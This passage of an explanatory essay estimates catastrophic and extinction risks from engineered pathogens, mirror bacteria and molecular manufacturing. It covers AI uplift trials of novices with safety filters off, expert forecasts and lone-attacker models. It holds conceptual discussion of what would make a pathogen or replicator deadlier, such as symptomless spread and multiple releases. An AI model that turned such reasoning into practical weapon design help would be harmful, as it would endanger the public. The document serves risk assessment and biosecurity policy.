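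*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) accepts the arithmetic but denies that anyone should correct for it. Survivors on dangerous planets do find misleadingly quiet records, but such survivors are rare. Take 10,000 planets where the chance of an eruption in any million years is one in two, and 10,000 where it is one in 11. After 11 million years, about 14 of the dangerous planets and 3,900 of the safer ones still have inhabitants. The inhabitants find exactly one eruption on about five of the dangerous planets and 390 of the safer ones. So anyone who finds exactly one eruption in 11 million years is probably on a safer planet, by odds of roughly 70 to 1, and is right to take the record at face value.

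The algebra explains why. If P is the chance of an eruption in each period and Q the chance of surviving one, the probability of a record with k eruptions in n periods, none of them fatal, is proportional to

P^k × (1 − P)^(n − k) × Q^k

Only the first two factors depend on P, and they are the same as for an ordinary coin that lands heads k times in n tosses. The deadliness of eruptions affects only Q^k, which multiplies the probability by the same amount whatever P is.

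Thomas answers the suspicion that survivors are in a special position by imagining an observer on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction, who learns the Earth's whole history. A long record without disaster would surely reassure the Martian about the Earth. People on Earth have the same facts, which are not weaker evidence just because those people could not have observed anything else. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, an earlier forum post, argued for a similar conclusion, though its author was extremely uncertain.

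Thomas concedes that a full analysis depends on contested principles about credence and chance. The count of planets above gives more weight to the kind of planet that has more survivors. Someone who rejects this weighting, perhaps because a vast universe would contain observers either way, can still accept part of the anthropic shadow. This is another form of the disagreement about self-indication, but it makes little difference to estimates of small risks from new technologies. In the earlier example, eighty years of survival lowered the credence in the higher hazard only from 50% to 48%, and a complete anthropic shadow would return it to 50%.

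### The urn of inventions

Humanity may have survived its inventions so far because it was lucky in what it invented. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People cannot put a ball back, because they cannot un-invent a technology.

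Humanity may have been very lucky that the materials for a nuclear bomb are rare. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass had been enough to cause a nuclear explosion. The physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the chain reaction in 1933, could not have kept the secret for long, since others would have discovered it too. Governments could not have confiscated all the world's glass and metal. Even in Bostrom's optimistic scenario, many cities are destroyed and people live in a police state.

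Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes in one of several basic ways. At present, states can't reliably stop small groups from acting in secret, the world has no dependable way to solve global problems together, and a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade, a threshold far short of extinction. Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

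The urn illustrates the problem but does not supply a probability. Engler and Fischer (2024) set out to quantify the risk in *Drawing blanks and winning*. Any such estimate is difficult partly because a long run of harmless inventions is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If none of n past inventions was a black ball, the chance per invention could still be nearly 3/n, by the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby used for laboratory infections. At that rate, the next n inventions would have a 95% chance of including a black ball. This calculation also assumes that future inventions resemble past ones, which is doubtful if the worry is about new kinds of tools.

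Bostrom distinguishes between how easy a weapon is to make and how much harm one use of it does. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build a weapon in a year. If it is a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably escape. If it is a pathogen that kills billions after a single release, Bostrom expects civilisation to fall within a few years, because only one group has to succeed.

### The many-actors sum

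The formula that turns a yearly hazard into a total also works with people in place of years. If each of N people can destroy the world, each does so in a given year with probability p, and they act independently, the yearly risk is

1 − (1 − p)^N

When the risk is small, it is close to N × p, so a tiny individual probability can produce a large total if enough people have the means.

*Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations* (Sotos, 2017) tries to estimate a realistic value of N for biology. In the research database PubMed, about 1.56 million author names appeared on papers about genetic techniques between 2008 and 2015, and some 180,000 appeared on five or more. These researchers could not end civilisation, but Sotos thought that a few innovations might give 10,000 people the means. In another scenario, a million hospital workers engineer viruses every day to treat cancer.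 The first and third rows below use Sotos's figures for the two scenarios, and the other rows each change one of the numbers.

| People with the means (N) | Yearly chance for each (p) | Risk per year | Risk per century | Years until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 10 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 700 |
| 180,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1.8% | 83% | 39 |
| 1 million | 1 in 1 billion | 0.1% | 9.5% | 700 |
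| 1 million | 1 in 10 million | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 7 |

Sotos models the loss of a civilisation's ability to send signals to other stars. Many people could survive that, so the figures are not extinction risks, although Sotos notes that the formula would also work for extinction. It would work for other technologies too. For nuclear weapons, Sotos puts N, the number of actors with the means to cause such a loss, at about two, the leaders of the United States and Russia. N could also include machine intelligences that had the means.

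The least realistic assumption in Sotos's model is that attacks never fail. If only a fraction s of attempts succeed, the yearly risk falls to about N × p × s. With one success in a thousand attempts, the 0.1% yearly risk in the first row falls to one in a million, or about 0.01% over a century. Aum Shinrikyo tried ten times to cause mass deaths with biological weapons and failed each time, and ending civilisation is much harder. A contagious pathogen would be somewhat easier to deliver, but the attacker would still have to make one that works, usually without being able to test it on people.

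Defences would reduce the risk further. Sotos answers that each defence may stop only one kind of attack, and that a new vaccine has to reach billions of people before the disease does. These are fair reasons to doubt that one invention would end the danger for good, but they do not justify assuming that every attack would succeed.

For a given average p, the risk cannot exceed N × p, and when the risk is small, assuming that people act independently puts it close to that maximum. If the 10,000 people worked in groups of 100 that always acted together, there would be only 100 separate decisions, and the risk would be about a hundred times lower. But one attack could inspire others, as Bostrom expects, which would raise p for everybody. This makes no difference in Sotos's model, because the first attack ends everything, but if attacks can fail, a failed one may lead to several more.

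People's actions can also be linked by an unmeasured common cause, such as how hard the weapon is to make. Sotos says that replacing a single value of p with a range makes survival less likely. That is true if p varies from person to person, but if everyone shares the same unknown p, the range makes survival more likely. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that p is one in a million and a 90% chance that it is zero. The average is one in 10 million, as in the first row, but the risk over a century is 6.3% instead of 9.5%.

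The value of p is the hardest to check. If R.I.S.E. and Aum Shinrikyo are the only groups that have tried to kill most of humanity, there has been about one attempt for every 150 billion person-years (two in about 50 years, in a world of some six billion people). Sotos's lower value, offered as optimistic, is one in a billion, which is 150 times higher. But p also includes accidents and folly, and almost everyone in those 50 years lacked the means for such an attack, so the historical rate is weak evidence of how a million people with the means would behave.

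## Genetic engineering: technical limits, laboratory trials and forecasts

An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people and still leave humanity a long way from extinction.

### Why killing everyone is so much harder

The world has about eight billion people, so fewer than one in 1.6 million would have to survive a disease for the population to fall below the forecasting tournament's threshold of 5,000. If a disease infected everyone and killed 99.9%, about eight million people would survive.

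Infecting everyone with a disease that spreads from person to person would also be hard, because some people have little contact with others. Examples include submarine crews, the staff of Antarctic bases and peoples who avoid outsiders. In 1918 the governor of American Samoa used quarantine to keep out pandemic influenza, and nobody there died of it. Neighbouring Western Samoa let an infected ship dock and lost about a fifth of its population. Most places are harder to close than a small island, and a group that relies on imported food or medicine can't stay isolated for ever. But a disease that killed most people elsewhere would also stop most of the ships and aircraft that could carry it to isolated groups.

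Immunity would protect some of the people the disease reached. People differ in their genes and in the infections they have already had, so a pathogen seldom kills everyone it infects, and those who recover usually resist it afterwards. People can also keep their distance and wear masks before anyone has identified the pathogen. Vaccines and drugs take longer, and they need working laboratories and factories, which a very deadly pandemic might shut down.

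There may also be a trade-off between spread and lethality. A host that dies quickly has less time to infect others, so natural selection can favour milder strains. When Australian scientists released a virus in 1950 to control rabbits, it killed more than 99% of those it infected. Within a few years milder strains had become common. These still killed most infected rabbits, but the species survived. The trade-off is not dependable protection, because a disease that kills only after it has been passed on can be lethal and still spread widely. That is why Bostrom's "doomsday virus" has a long phase without symptoms. Its designer would have to combine that delay with easy spread and near-certain death, and the combination would have to last through billions of infections while the virus mutated. The designer could not test whether it would last without releasing the virus.

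An attacker might try to get around these limits by releasing several pathogens at once. If three pathogens each killed 99% of people, and the chances of surviving each were independent, one person in a million would survive all three, or about 8,000 people. But the people most likely to escape the first pathogen, because they live in remote places or have shelters and stored food, are also the most likely to escape the other two. If 0.1% of people were beyond the reach of any disease, eight million would survive however many pathogens the attacker released.

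A better reply is that a pathogen could cause extinction without killing everyone directly. Survivors would still have to feed themselves and raise children without the farms, power stations and hospitals they had relied on. Nobody knows how many scattered groups would manage it, so Millett and Snyder-Beattie could only guess that one in ten attacks with five billion deaths would end in extinction.

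### The warning about mirror bacteria

Most of these limits might not apply to mirror bacteria, the subject of a 2024 warning that 38 scientists in nine countries published with a 300-page technical report. In natural life, nearly all the amino acids that make up proteins are "left-handed", and the sugars in DNA are "right-handed". A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shapes of their molecules, so they might not respond to it. According to Hunt (2024), in *Scientists warn of ‘unprecedented’ risks of research into mirror life*, the scientists had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose major risks. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, in The Straits Times, reports that several had regarded making them as a long-term scientific goal.

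If the immune system did not clear mirror bacteria, an infected body would be a mild, nutrient-rich place for them to grow. *Microbial Primer*, a short review, concludes that even a mirror bacterium without toxins or other special means of causing disease would therefore be extremely dangerous. It would not need people to pass it on, because it might also live in the wider environment, where the viruses and other predators that keep natural bacteria in check would probably not attack it. Closing a harbour would do little to stop an organism already spreading through soil and wild animals. The bacterium would also face no evolutionary pressure to become milder, since it would not depend on keeping its hosts alive. It could also kill crops and livestock, so people who avoided infection might starve.

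Each part of this argument is open to doubt. Many nutrients in nature would have the wrong handedness for a mirror bacterium, so it would have to be fairly robust to survive outside a laboratory. The immune system might also have some defence against it. *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* points out that some natural bacteria have capsules containing mirror-form amino acids, and that a vaccine has produced antibodies against one of them. But according to the same article, immune responses that depend on T cells would probably fail, because the body could not cut up mirror proteins to recognise them.

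Nobody can make a mirror bacterium yet. The 2024 group thought doing so was at least a decade away, and that managing it within a decade would take an effort on the scale of the Human Genome Project. In Chemistry World's *Pause work on ‘mirror life’, recommends panel of international experts*, Ting Zhu, a biochemist in Hangzhou who works on mirror-image molecules, said he did not expect anyone to make a complete one in the foreseeable future, though he supported the group's caution.

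The group wrote that it "cannot rule out" lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans, but it did not estimate a probability. Jonathan Jones, a co-author, called the risk of something bad happening low and the consequences "really awful". An extinction estimate would require judging how likely it is that someone builds a robust mirror bacterium, that it escapes and thrives, and that people cannot protect enough food and shelter to live alongside it.

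The warning has probably made the first of these less likely. Several American funders have said they will not pay for work aimed at creating mirror life, according to The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. The US National Academies held a workshop on the risks, and the Carnegie Endowment describes an international working group on policy. A brief from the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, quoted by the United Nations University, warns of a catastrophic threat to humanity "in some scenarios". But interest in building mirror life continues. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports on symposia in Japan where speakers discussed the dangers but also new drugs, "mirror silk" and the economic benefits of making mirror life.

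In *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, Kalra, Crawford and colleagues (2026) recommend that the United States renounce mirror life even if it suspects other countries of pursuing it. They argue that governments must act before the first mirror organism exists, because afterwards it may be too late to contain it. They also think that some people might go ahead anyway, because they reject the warnings or believe they could control the result.

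### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

Building a mirror bacterium would take a large team of experts, but most of the worry about AI and biology concerns untrained people who might use a chatbot to make an existing virus. Researchers call the improvement AI makes to a person's abilities "uplift". By early 2025, AI models were scoring higher than specialists on written tests. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems. It was less clear whether a beginner could turn such answers into a working experiment.

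Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. Their non-profit organisation, Active Site, recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, none with more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, with the models' safety filters off, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked without human guidance on five tasks that together resemble building a harmless virus, used in gene therapy, from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

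Four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the trial's main measure. That difference could easily be chance, but with so few successes, the trial could also have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rate they observed, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

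Other measures suggest that AI helped a little. In the AI group, 69% succeeded in growing human cells, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. After seeing the low success rates, Hong and colleagues pooled the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.6.

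AI helped much more with work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), novices with only the internet answered about 5% of questions correctly, while those who also had AI answered over 17% correctly. AI may have helped less in the laboratory because work there depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing a task or watching others do it. Participants in both groups of the Active Site trial said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model.

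The AI models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that many had started lab work with a plan that could not have worked. It concludes that some failures that had looked like a lack of hands-on skill came from the models' mistakes. Models from 2026 no longer make several of those mistakes and handle badly worded questions better, so a new trial might find more uplift.

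The trial is therefore good evidence that mid-2025 models did not give beginners a virologist's skills in eight weeks, but weak evidence about late-2026 models. It was also easier than a real attack in some ways, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and split the work into separate tasks. But a real attacker might have more than eight weeks, or start with more training.

### How well people predicted the result

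Before the trial ended, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the outcome. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that most respondents expected both groups in the trial to do better than they did, and expected AI to make a large difference.

| Share completing the three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
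|---|---|---|
| Median forecast, all respondents | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Superforecasters made the most accurate predictions and virologists the least accurate, perhaps because people who have done a procedure for years forget how hard it is for a beginner. The ranking could also be partly luck, since it comes from one trial and only 17 virologists. Even the superforecasters wrongly expected AI to double the success rate.

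The respondents also estimated the chance that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did at least $1 trillion in damage. The median was 0.3%, but the middle half of the answers ranged from 0.005% to 1%. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result of the trial, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell to 0.2%.

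Such a small change is reasonable, even after a surprising result, because outbreaks can also come from laboratory accidents or trained scientists, and a trial of beginners has little bearing on either. When Parry and colleagues asked about a hypothetical future trial in which AI raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median risk rose only to 0.7%.

### Forecasts that depend on what AI can do

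The Forecasting Research Institute had already put a similar question to 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters. Its *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert saw a 0.3% chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. That is within the 0.1% to 1.4% a year that Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates imply for accidents at 14 influenza laboratories alone, so the experts could have given that estimate without thinking a terrorist attack at all likely.

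The experts then estimated what the risk would be if AI models had reached certain levels of ability by early 2026. If a model could match a top team of virologists on a written troubleshooting test, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.5%, up from 0.3%. Over 25 years, a steady yearly risk of 1.5% would mean about a 31% chance of at least one such epidemic, compared with about 7% at 0.3%. o3 had matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey, though most participants had not expected a model to do so until after 2030. Models had probably met another of the conditions as well.

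The experts' 1.5% is better read as a forecast for a world in which AI actually gives people a virologist's abilities than as their estimate of the risk now that o3 has passed the test. o3 was among the models available in the Active Site trial, where people with AI completed the core tasks no more often than people without it. The experts had apparently expected a model that passed the test to be more useful in a laboratory than o3 turned out to be. Parry and colleagues' respondents gave their forecasts after o3 had passed, and their median was still 0.3%. The two medians are not strictly comparable, because these respondents were mostly a different kind of sample, with many more superforecasters. Newer models may come closer to giving people a virologist's abilities, but the written test can't show whether they have.

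The experts thought that safeguards would remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus, the median yearly risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies kept the weights of their leading models private and stopped users from bypassing safety rules, and if the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to check both customers and orders. The United States has since imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, which biosecurity experts gave "tempered praise", according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. But the 0.4% forecast assumed that all of these measures were in place, and rules for private models would not restrain someone using an equally capable model that anyone can download.

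### A model of the lone attacker

The experts gave a single number for everything that could go wrong. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, instead breaks one scenario into steps. In it, one to five people without the backing of a state or terrorist organisation make a virus and start an epidemic that kills more than 10,000 people. Righetti, also a senior author of the Active Site trial, used past cases, a forecasting survey and expert interviews to put a number on each step.

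The model starts with the number of people at three levels of training and how many of them could make a virus in a laboratory. It assumes that between a third and two-thirds of those who could, depending on their training, would be caught or stopped. It then multiplies the remaining number by the chance that such a person attempts an attack in a given year, and by the chance that a released virus spreads widely. Righetti ran the calculation for the present and for a future in which people can get guidance from AI on both laboratory work and planning an attack.

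| Step | Present | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Could make a virus: biology PhDs with laboratory training (about 150,000 people) | 20% | 40% |
| Could make a virus: science and engineering graduates (about 20 million) | 1% | 11% |
| Could make a virus: others (about 200 million) | 0.1% | 1% |
| People able to do it without being stopped | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Attempts a year per million such people, in the three groups | 0.3, 0.03 and 0.01 | 0.3, 0.06 and 0.02 |
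| Chance that an attempt becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of an epidemic | 0.15% | 1.0% |
| Deaths if an epidemic occurs | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Expected deaths a year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The results come from simulations that vary every input, so multiplying the central figures in the table does not give exactly the same results. The yearly chance of an epidemic could be anywhere from 0.02% to 1.4% at present, and from 0.15% to 13% with AI coaching. Six experts and five superforecasters who reviewed the model gave somewhat lower medians of 0.1% and 0.6%.

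Most of the increase comes from the 20 million graduates, because AI coaching raises the share who could make a virus from 1% to 11%. In the Active Site trial, people using AI models from mid-2025 did slightly worse than people with only the internet. But at the top of the trial's margin of error, AI users would have succeeded 2.6 times as often, or about 17% of the time against 6.6%, so the trial does not quite rule out an increase of ten percentage points.

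The number of attempts is harder to check. A 0.15% annual chance of an epidemic, with one attempt in five causing one, implies an attempt about once in 130 years at present. With AI coaching, the figure is about once in 20 years. The present rate gives each of the 89,000 people with the means roughly a one in 12 million chance of making an attempt in a given year, close to the one in 10 million that Sotos used. The two models reach very different conclusions because Sotos assumed that every attack would end civilisation, whereas Righetti expects most to cause no epidemic and the rest to kill about 2.5 million people.

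Righetti's scenario leaves out states, larger groups and attacks with bacteria such as anthrax, so the estimate is best seen as a lower bound on the total biological risk from AI with these abilities. Righetti also mostly assumes that AI spreads skills experts already have. If AI could also help attackers discover new viruses, expected deaths would rise to 50,000 a year.

### From 100,000 deaths to extinction

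An epidemic that kills 100,000 people kills about one in 80,000 people worldwide. Even 10 million deaths, the top of Righetti's range, would be about one person in 800. To estimate the risk of extinction from these forecasts, someone has to estimate what share of such epidemics would go on to kill nearly everyone.

Millett and Snyder-Beattie put the chance that a laboratory pandemic would lead to existential catastrophe at one in 10,000. If the same share applied to the epidemics in the expert survey, a 0.3% yearly risk of such an epidemic would imply a 0.003% chance of existential catastrophe over a century, and a 1.5% yearly risk would imply 0.015%. Millett and Snyder-Beattie's power law for terrorist attacks, combined with their guess about social collapse, gives a share of about one in 2,200, which would make both results more than four times higher. Both shares are largely guesswork.

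At 0.3% a year, we would expect about 0.3 such epidemics in a century. For the risk of extinction over that century to be as high as 1%, about one in 30 of them would have to cause human extinction. At 1.5% a year, it would be about one in 150. Either fraction is very hard to believe for the epidemics in Righetti's model, in which someone with modest resources copies an existing virus and most people are in no danger of dying from it.

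Someone who puts the risk as high as 1% must therefore be thinking mainly of other cases, such as a state programme that goes wrong, a mirror bacterium, or a skilled group that designs something far worse than any known disease. Specialists may give such cases more weight than generalists do. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that biorisk experts in the 2022 tournament generally gave higher probabilities of catastrophe and extinction than superforecasters did. A trial of beginners provides almost no evidence about these cases, because it measures whether AI lets more people do what experts already do. The risk of extinction depends much more on whether AI enables the best experts to make something that nobody can make now.

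## Molecular manufacturing: a risk estimated before the technology exists

Nobody has built anything like the machines that Eric Drexler proposed, whereas people who want to design a pathogen can start from organisms that already work. An estimate of the danger from molecular manufacturing therefore has to begin with whether Drexler's machines are possible.

### Drexler's proposal

Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random until they react. Drexler proposed guiding reactive molecules mechanically, so that each one bonds at a chosen place. Open Philanthropy's published notes on a 2015 conversation with Drexler describe arrays of tiny devices that guide the molecules.

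Living cells already do something similar. A ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, joins amino acids one by one in the order that genetic instructions specify. Snodin (2022), in *My thoughts on nanotechnology strategy research as an EA cause area*, takes this as proof that machines a few billionths of a metre across can assemble molecules into useful products. Drexler's full proposal, however, calls for a system with no example in nature, in which very stiff parts work in a vacuum, perform many operations a second and pass their output to larger and larger assembly machines.

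To change the world, the technology would also have to be cheap and fast. Snodin's threshold is products that cost no more than $1,000 a kilogram, made by machinery that produces its own weight in goods within three days. If those goods were more machinery, capacity could double every three days. One kilogram of machinery would become more than a million tonnes in 90 days if it had enough energy and raw materials.

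### Runaway replication

The best-known fear is that self-copying machines will escape and eat the living world. Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, worked out how fast this could happen. If a machine takes time τ to copy itself and every new part goes to work at once, a starting mass M grows after time t to

M × e^(t/τ)

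Freitas estimated that the simplest machine able to live on all kinds of organic matter would have about 70 million atoms and need at least 100 seconds to copy itself. Life on Earth weighs about five trillion tonnes and contains enough carbon for about 1.2 trillion tonnes of such machines. By the formula alone, a single machine's descendants would reach 1.2 trillion tonnes in 76 copying times, or about two hours.

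The machines would also have to spread. They would take about a month to cover the Earth if they drifted on the wind from one place, but an attacker could cut that to about 40 minutes by releasing them at a million evenly spaced sites.

Waste heat is a more serious obstacle. Freitas expected machines of this kind to give off about 100 megajoules for every kilogram they built. In their last doubling, the machines would consume the second half of the biosphere and release about 5 × 10²³ joules. The Earth can shed extra heat only by getting warmer and radiating more. If it were 4°C warmer, it would radiate about 10¹⁶ watts more than it receives from the Sun, so the heat from the last doubling would take about 20 months to escape. Machines that replicated faster would make the planet hotter. Above 100°C, water would boil and the machines could no longer use chemistry that depends on liquid water.

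| Heat released per kilogram built | Last doubling, with 4°C of warming | Last doubling, with the surface at 100°C |
|---|---|---|
| 100 megajoules | 20 months | 12 days |
| 0.1 megajoules | 14 hours | 17 minutes |

The lower row shows how much depends on efficiency. Drexler thought 0.1 megajoules might be possible in theory, but Freitas knew of no design that could achieve it. Even after billions of years of evolution, plants and other organisms that capture sunlight use about 38 megajoules for each kilogram of carbon they fix.

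Freitas concluded that satellites would detect the heat from the machines early enough for people to respond. This is a good argument against the biosphere turning to dust within days, as Drexler had warned in 1986, but a weaker one against human extinction. All living people make up less than 0.01% of the world's biomass, so machines that attacked only people would release comparatively little heat. Freitas also considered attackers whose machines multiply quietly and start destroying things only once there are enough of them.

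In another of Freitas's scenarios, the machines float in the air, build copies of themselves from its gases and run on sunlight until they block out the Sun. Starting from a single machine, they could do this in as little as two days, with only three and a half hours between the first 1% of dimming and darkness. Freitas thought such machines would be very difficult to make. The proposed defence is a fleet of robots that do not copy themselves, launched from a million sites and trailing a fine net that would sweep the whole atmosphere in about a day. Somebody would have to build and position the fleet beforehand because there would be so little warning.

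In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) repeat that defences should be feasible but would take significant effort to develop. They also argue that banning research would mostly slow down the responsible groups that might build those defences. Bill Joy, whose essay had prompted much of this discussion, objected that a defensive shield would itself be dangerous because it might attack the biosphere it was supposed to protect.

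A manufacturer has no use for such a machine, which is a simpler reason to doubt that the disaster would begin by accident. Chris Phoenix and Drexler made this case in a 2004 paper, *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*. Drexler (2004) summarises it in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, writing that systems that do not replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. The machines can sit in fixed positions inside a factory, like the equipment on an assembly line, and work on chemicals that people supply. They don't need to move about, find food or carry plans for copying themselves. The factory can still make parts for a second factory, so production can grow exponentially, but only while people keep supplying it.

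A free-living replicator would need all the abilities that the factory leaves out, and Freitas likewise thought it highly unlikely that one could arise solely by accident. Someone could still build one deliberately, but that would be abuse, and a person who wanted to do harm with a molecular factory would have easier weapons available.

### Cheap weapons and an unstable arms race

By 2004 Drexler was complaining that talk of "grey goo", or runaway replication, had drawn attention away from strategic competition between states. In *Global Challenges*, a review of twelve risks to civilisation, Pamlin and Armstrong (2015) also treat runaway replication as a minor part of the problem. They worry more that small groups could quickly build large arsenals of new weapons or familiar ones, such as drones and cruise missiles. If the technology also made it easy to extract uranium and separate its isotopes,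 those groups could build nuclear bombs.

Molecular manufacturing could also make war between states more likely. Nuclear deterrence has been fairly stable partly because each side knows roughly what the other has and neither can change the balance quickly. If factories could double their capacity every three days, a state that started 30 days before its rival would have about a thousand times its rival's capacity, until it ran short of energy, materials or land. Counting a rival's weapons would show little about what it might have a month later, so each side would have a reason to strike first. Pamlin and Armstrong add that countries able to make everything at home would trade less, and so have less to lose from a war.

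The same factories could make defence easier by producing cheap sensors to watch for secret arsenals. Snodin also thinks it plausible that states would replace their nuclear and biological weapons with more useful ones that are less likely to end civilisation. Nobody knows whether the technology would help attack or defence more.

Even a very destructive war fought with such weapons would probably leave survivors. Pamlin and Armstrong think extinction is likely only as a long-term result, if civilisation collapses and the survivors cannot rebuild before something else kills them. Weapons that stayed active after the war would make rebuilding harder, while any factories that still worked would make it easier. This path to extinction is less direct than a pathogen that infects everyone, and its probability depends mostly on how well people recover.

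### Whether it can be built

Drexler's most prominent critic was Richard Smalley, a chemist who had shared a Nobel Prize for discovering a ball-shaped form of carbon. In 2001 Smalley argued that putting every atom in its place "would require magic fingers". He said a machine would need several fingers to hold individual atoms, and because the fingers would also be made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into the space where a reaction happens. They would also be too sticky, because an atom that bonded to a finger might not come off.

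Drexler answered in an open letter, reprinted in *Drexler Smalley Debate*, that the proposed assemblers "neither have nor need" such fingers. Enzymes and ribosomes bring reactive molecules together without gripping each atom, and an assembler would only have to do the same. *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003) introduced a further exchange in *Chemical & Engineering News*. According to the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded, Smalley accepted in that exchange that something like an enzyme or a ribosome could do precise chemistry.

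Smalley then objected that enzymes work in water, which rules out many of the materials Drexler wanted to build with. Drexler replied that the full system would work in a vacuum and use machinery quite unlike an enzyme. Ribosomes already place molecules, so the remaining dispute was whether dry, stiff machines could do so reliably with other materials. Neither man had an experiment that could settle it.

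The American journal The New Atlantis wrote in 2004 that nobody had sustained a scientific case against Drexler's ideas since he published them in detail in 1992. That is some evidence in their favour, though fewer people try to refute a design that few are trying to build. The same year, Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering reported that they had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such machines were possible. In 2006 a committee of the US National Academies was more neutral. It thought nobody could yet predict how fast, accurate or efficient these systems might become, and recommended experiments to find out.

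Experimenters have followed two routes. The first uses a scanning probe microscope, whose fine needle can push single atoms across a surface. IBM first showed this in 1989, and Snodin judged in 2022 that the technique had improved little since. Zyvex, the company where Freitas worked, and a project at the Canadian Bank Note company were pursuing this route. The second route, which Snodin considers more promising, starts with proteins or DNA, which already fold into exact shapes, and uses them to build progressively stiffer machines. Protein design has advanced enough to earn its pioneer David Baker a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, but as of 2022 nobody had used a protein structure to hold molecules in position and assemble them.

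Snodin roughly guessed that researchers had come about a tenth of the way to molecular manufacturing in 35 years. At that pace, the rest would take more than three centuries. But progress has been slow partly because little effort has gone into it. Snodin estimated well-directed spending at only $10 million to $100 million a year, and the first steps have few commercial uses that would attract more.

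### Building a probability

For a technology that does not exist, the risk over a given period is a product of three factors:

P(it is feasible) × P(it arrives in the period, if feasible) × P(catastrophe, if it arrives)

Snodin's review gives a 20% to 70% chance that "advanced nanotechnology", which includes Drexler's design and others with similar powers, is feasible. If it is, the review's median arrival date is 2110. The economist Robin Hanson guessed in 2013 that something similar was 100 to 300 years away.

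For the years up to 2040, Snodin considers two routes. The first does not involve transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Snodin gives it a 1% to 2% chance. In the second, transformative AI comes first and speeds up the work:

16% (such AI arrives by 2040) × 50% (the technology is feasible) × 40% (it then arrives by 2040) ≈ 3%

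Together the two routes give 4% to 5%. Snodin calls these numbers "very made up", but writing down each step lets readers change any number they disagree with and recalculate the total.

Snodin does not estimate the third factor, the chance of catastrophe. The review gives a 70% chance of very dramatic effects if the technology arrives within about 20 years and before transformative AI, but those effects could be good or bad. The risk of extinction by 2040 would be about 0.05% if the technology's arrival had a 1% chance of causing it, and about 0.5% if that chance were 10%.

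Pamlin and Armstrong put the total chance that nanotechnology has an "infinite impact" within a century at 0.01%. An infinite impact means that either everyone dies or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers. They put the total chance of passing an "infinite threshold", an event bad enough that it could eventually lead to such an outcome, at 0.8%. These figures imply that only about one such event in 80 would end that way. Pamlin and Armstrong were trying to assemble existing estimates so that others could improve on them, and they describe the uncertainty as significant.

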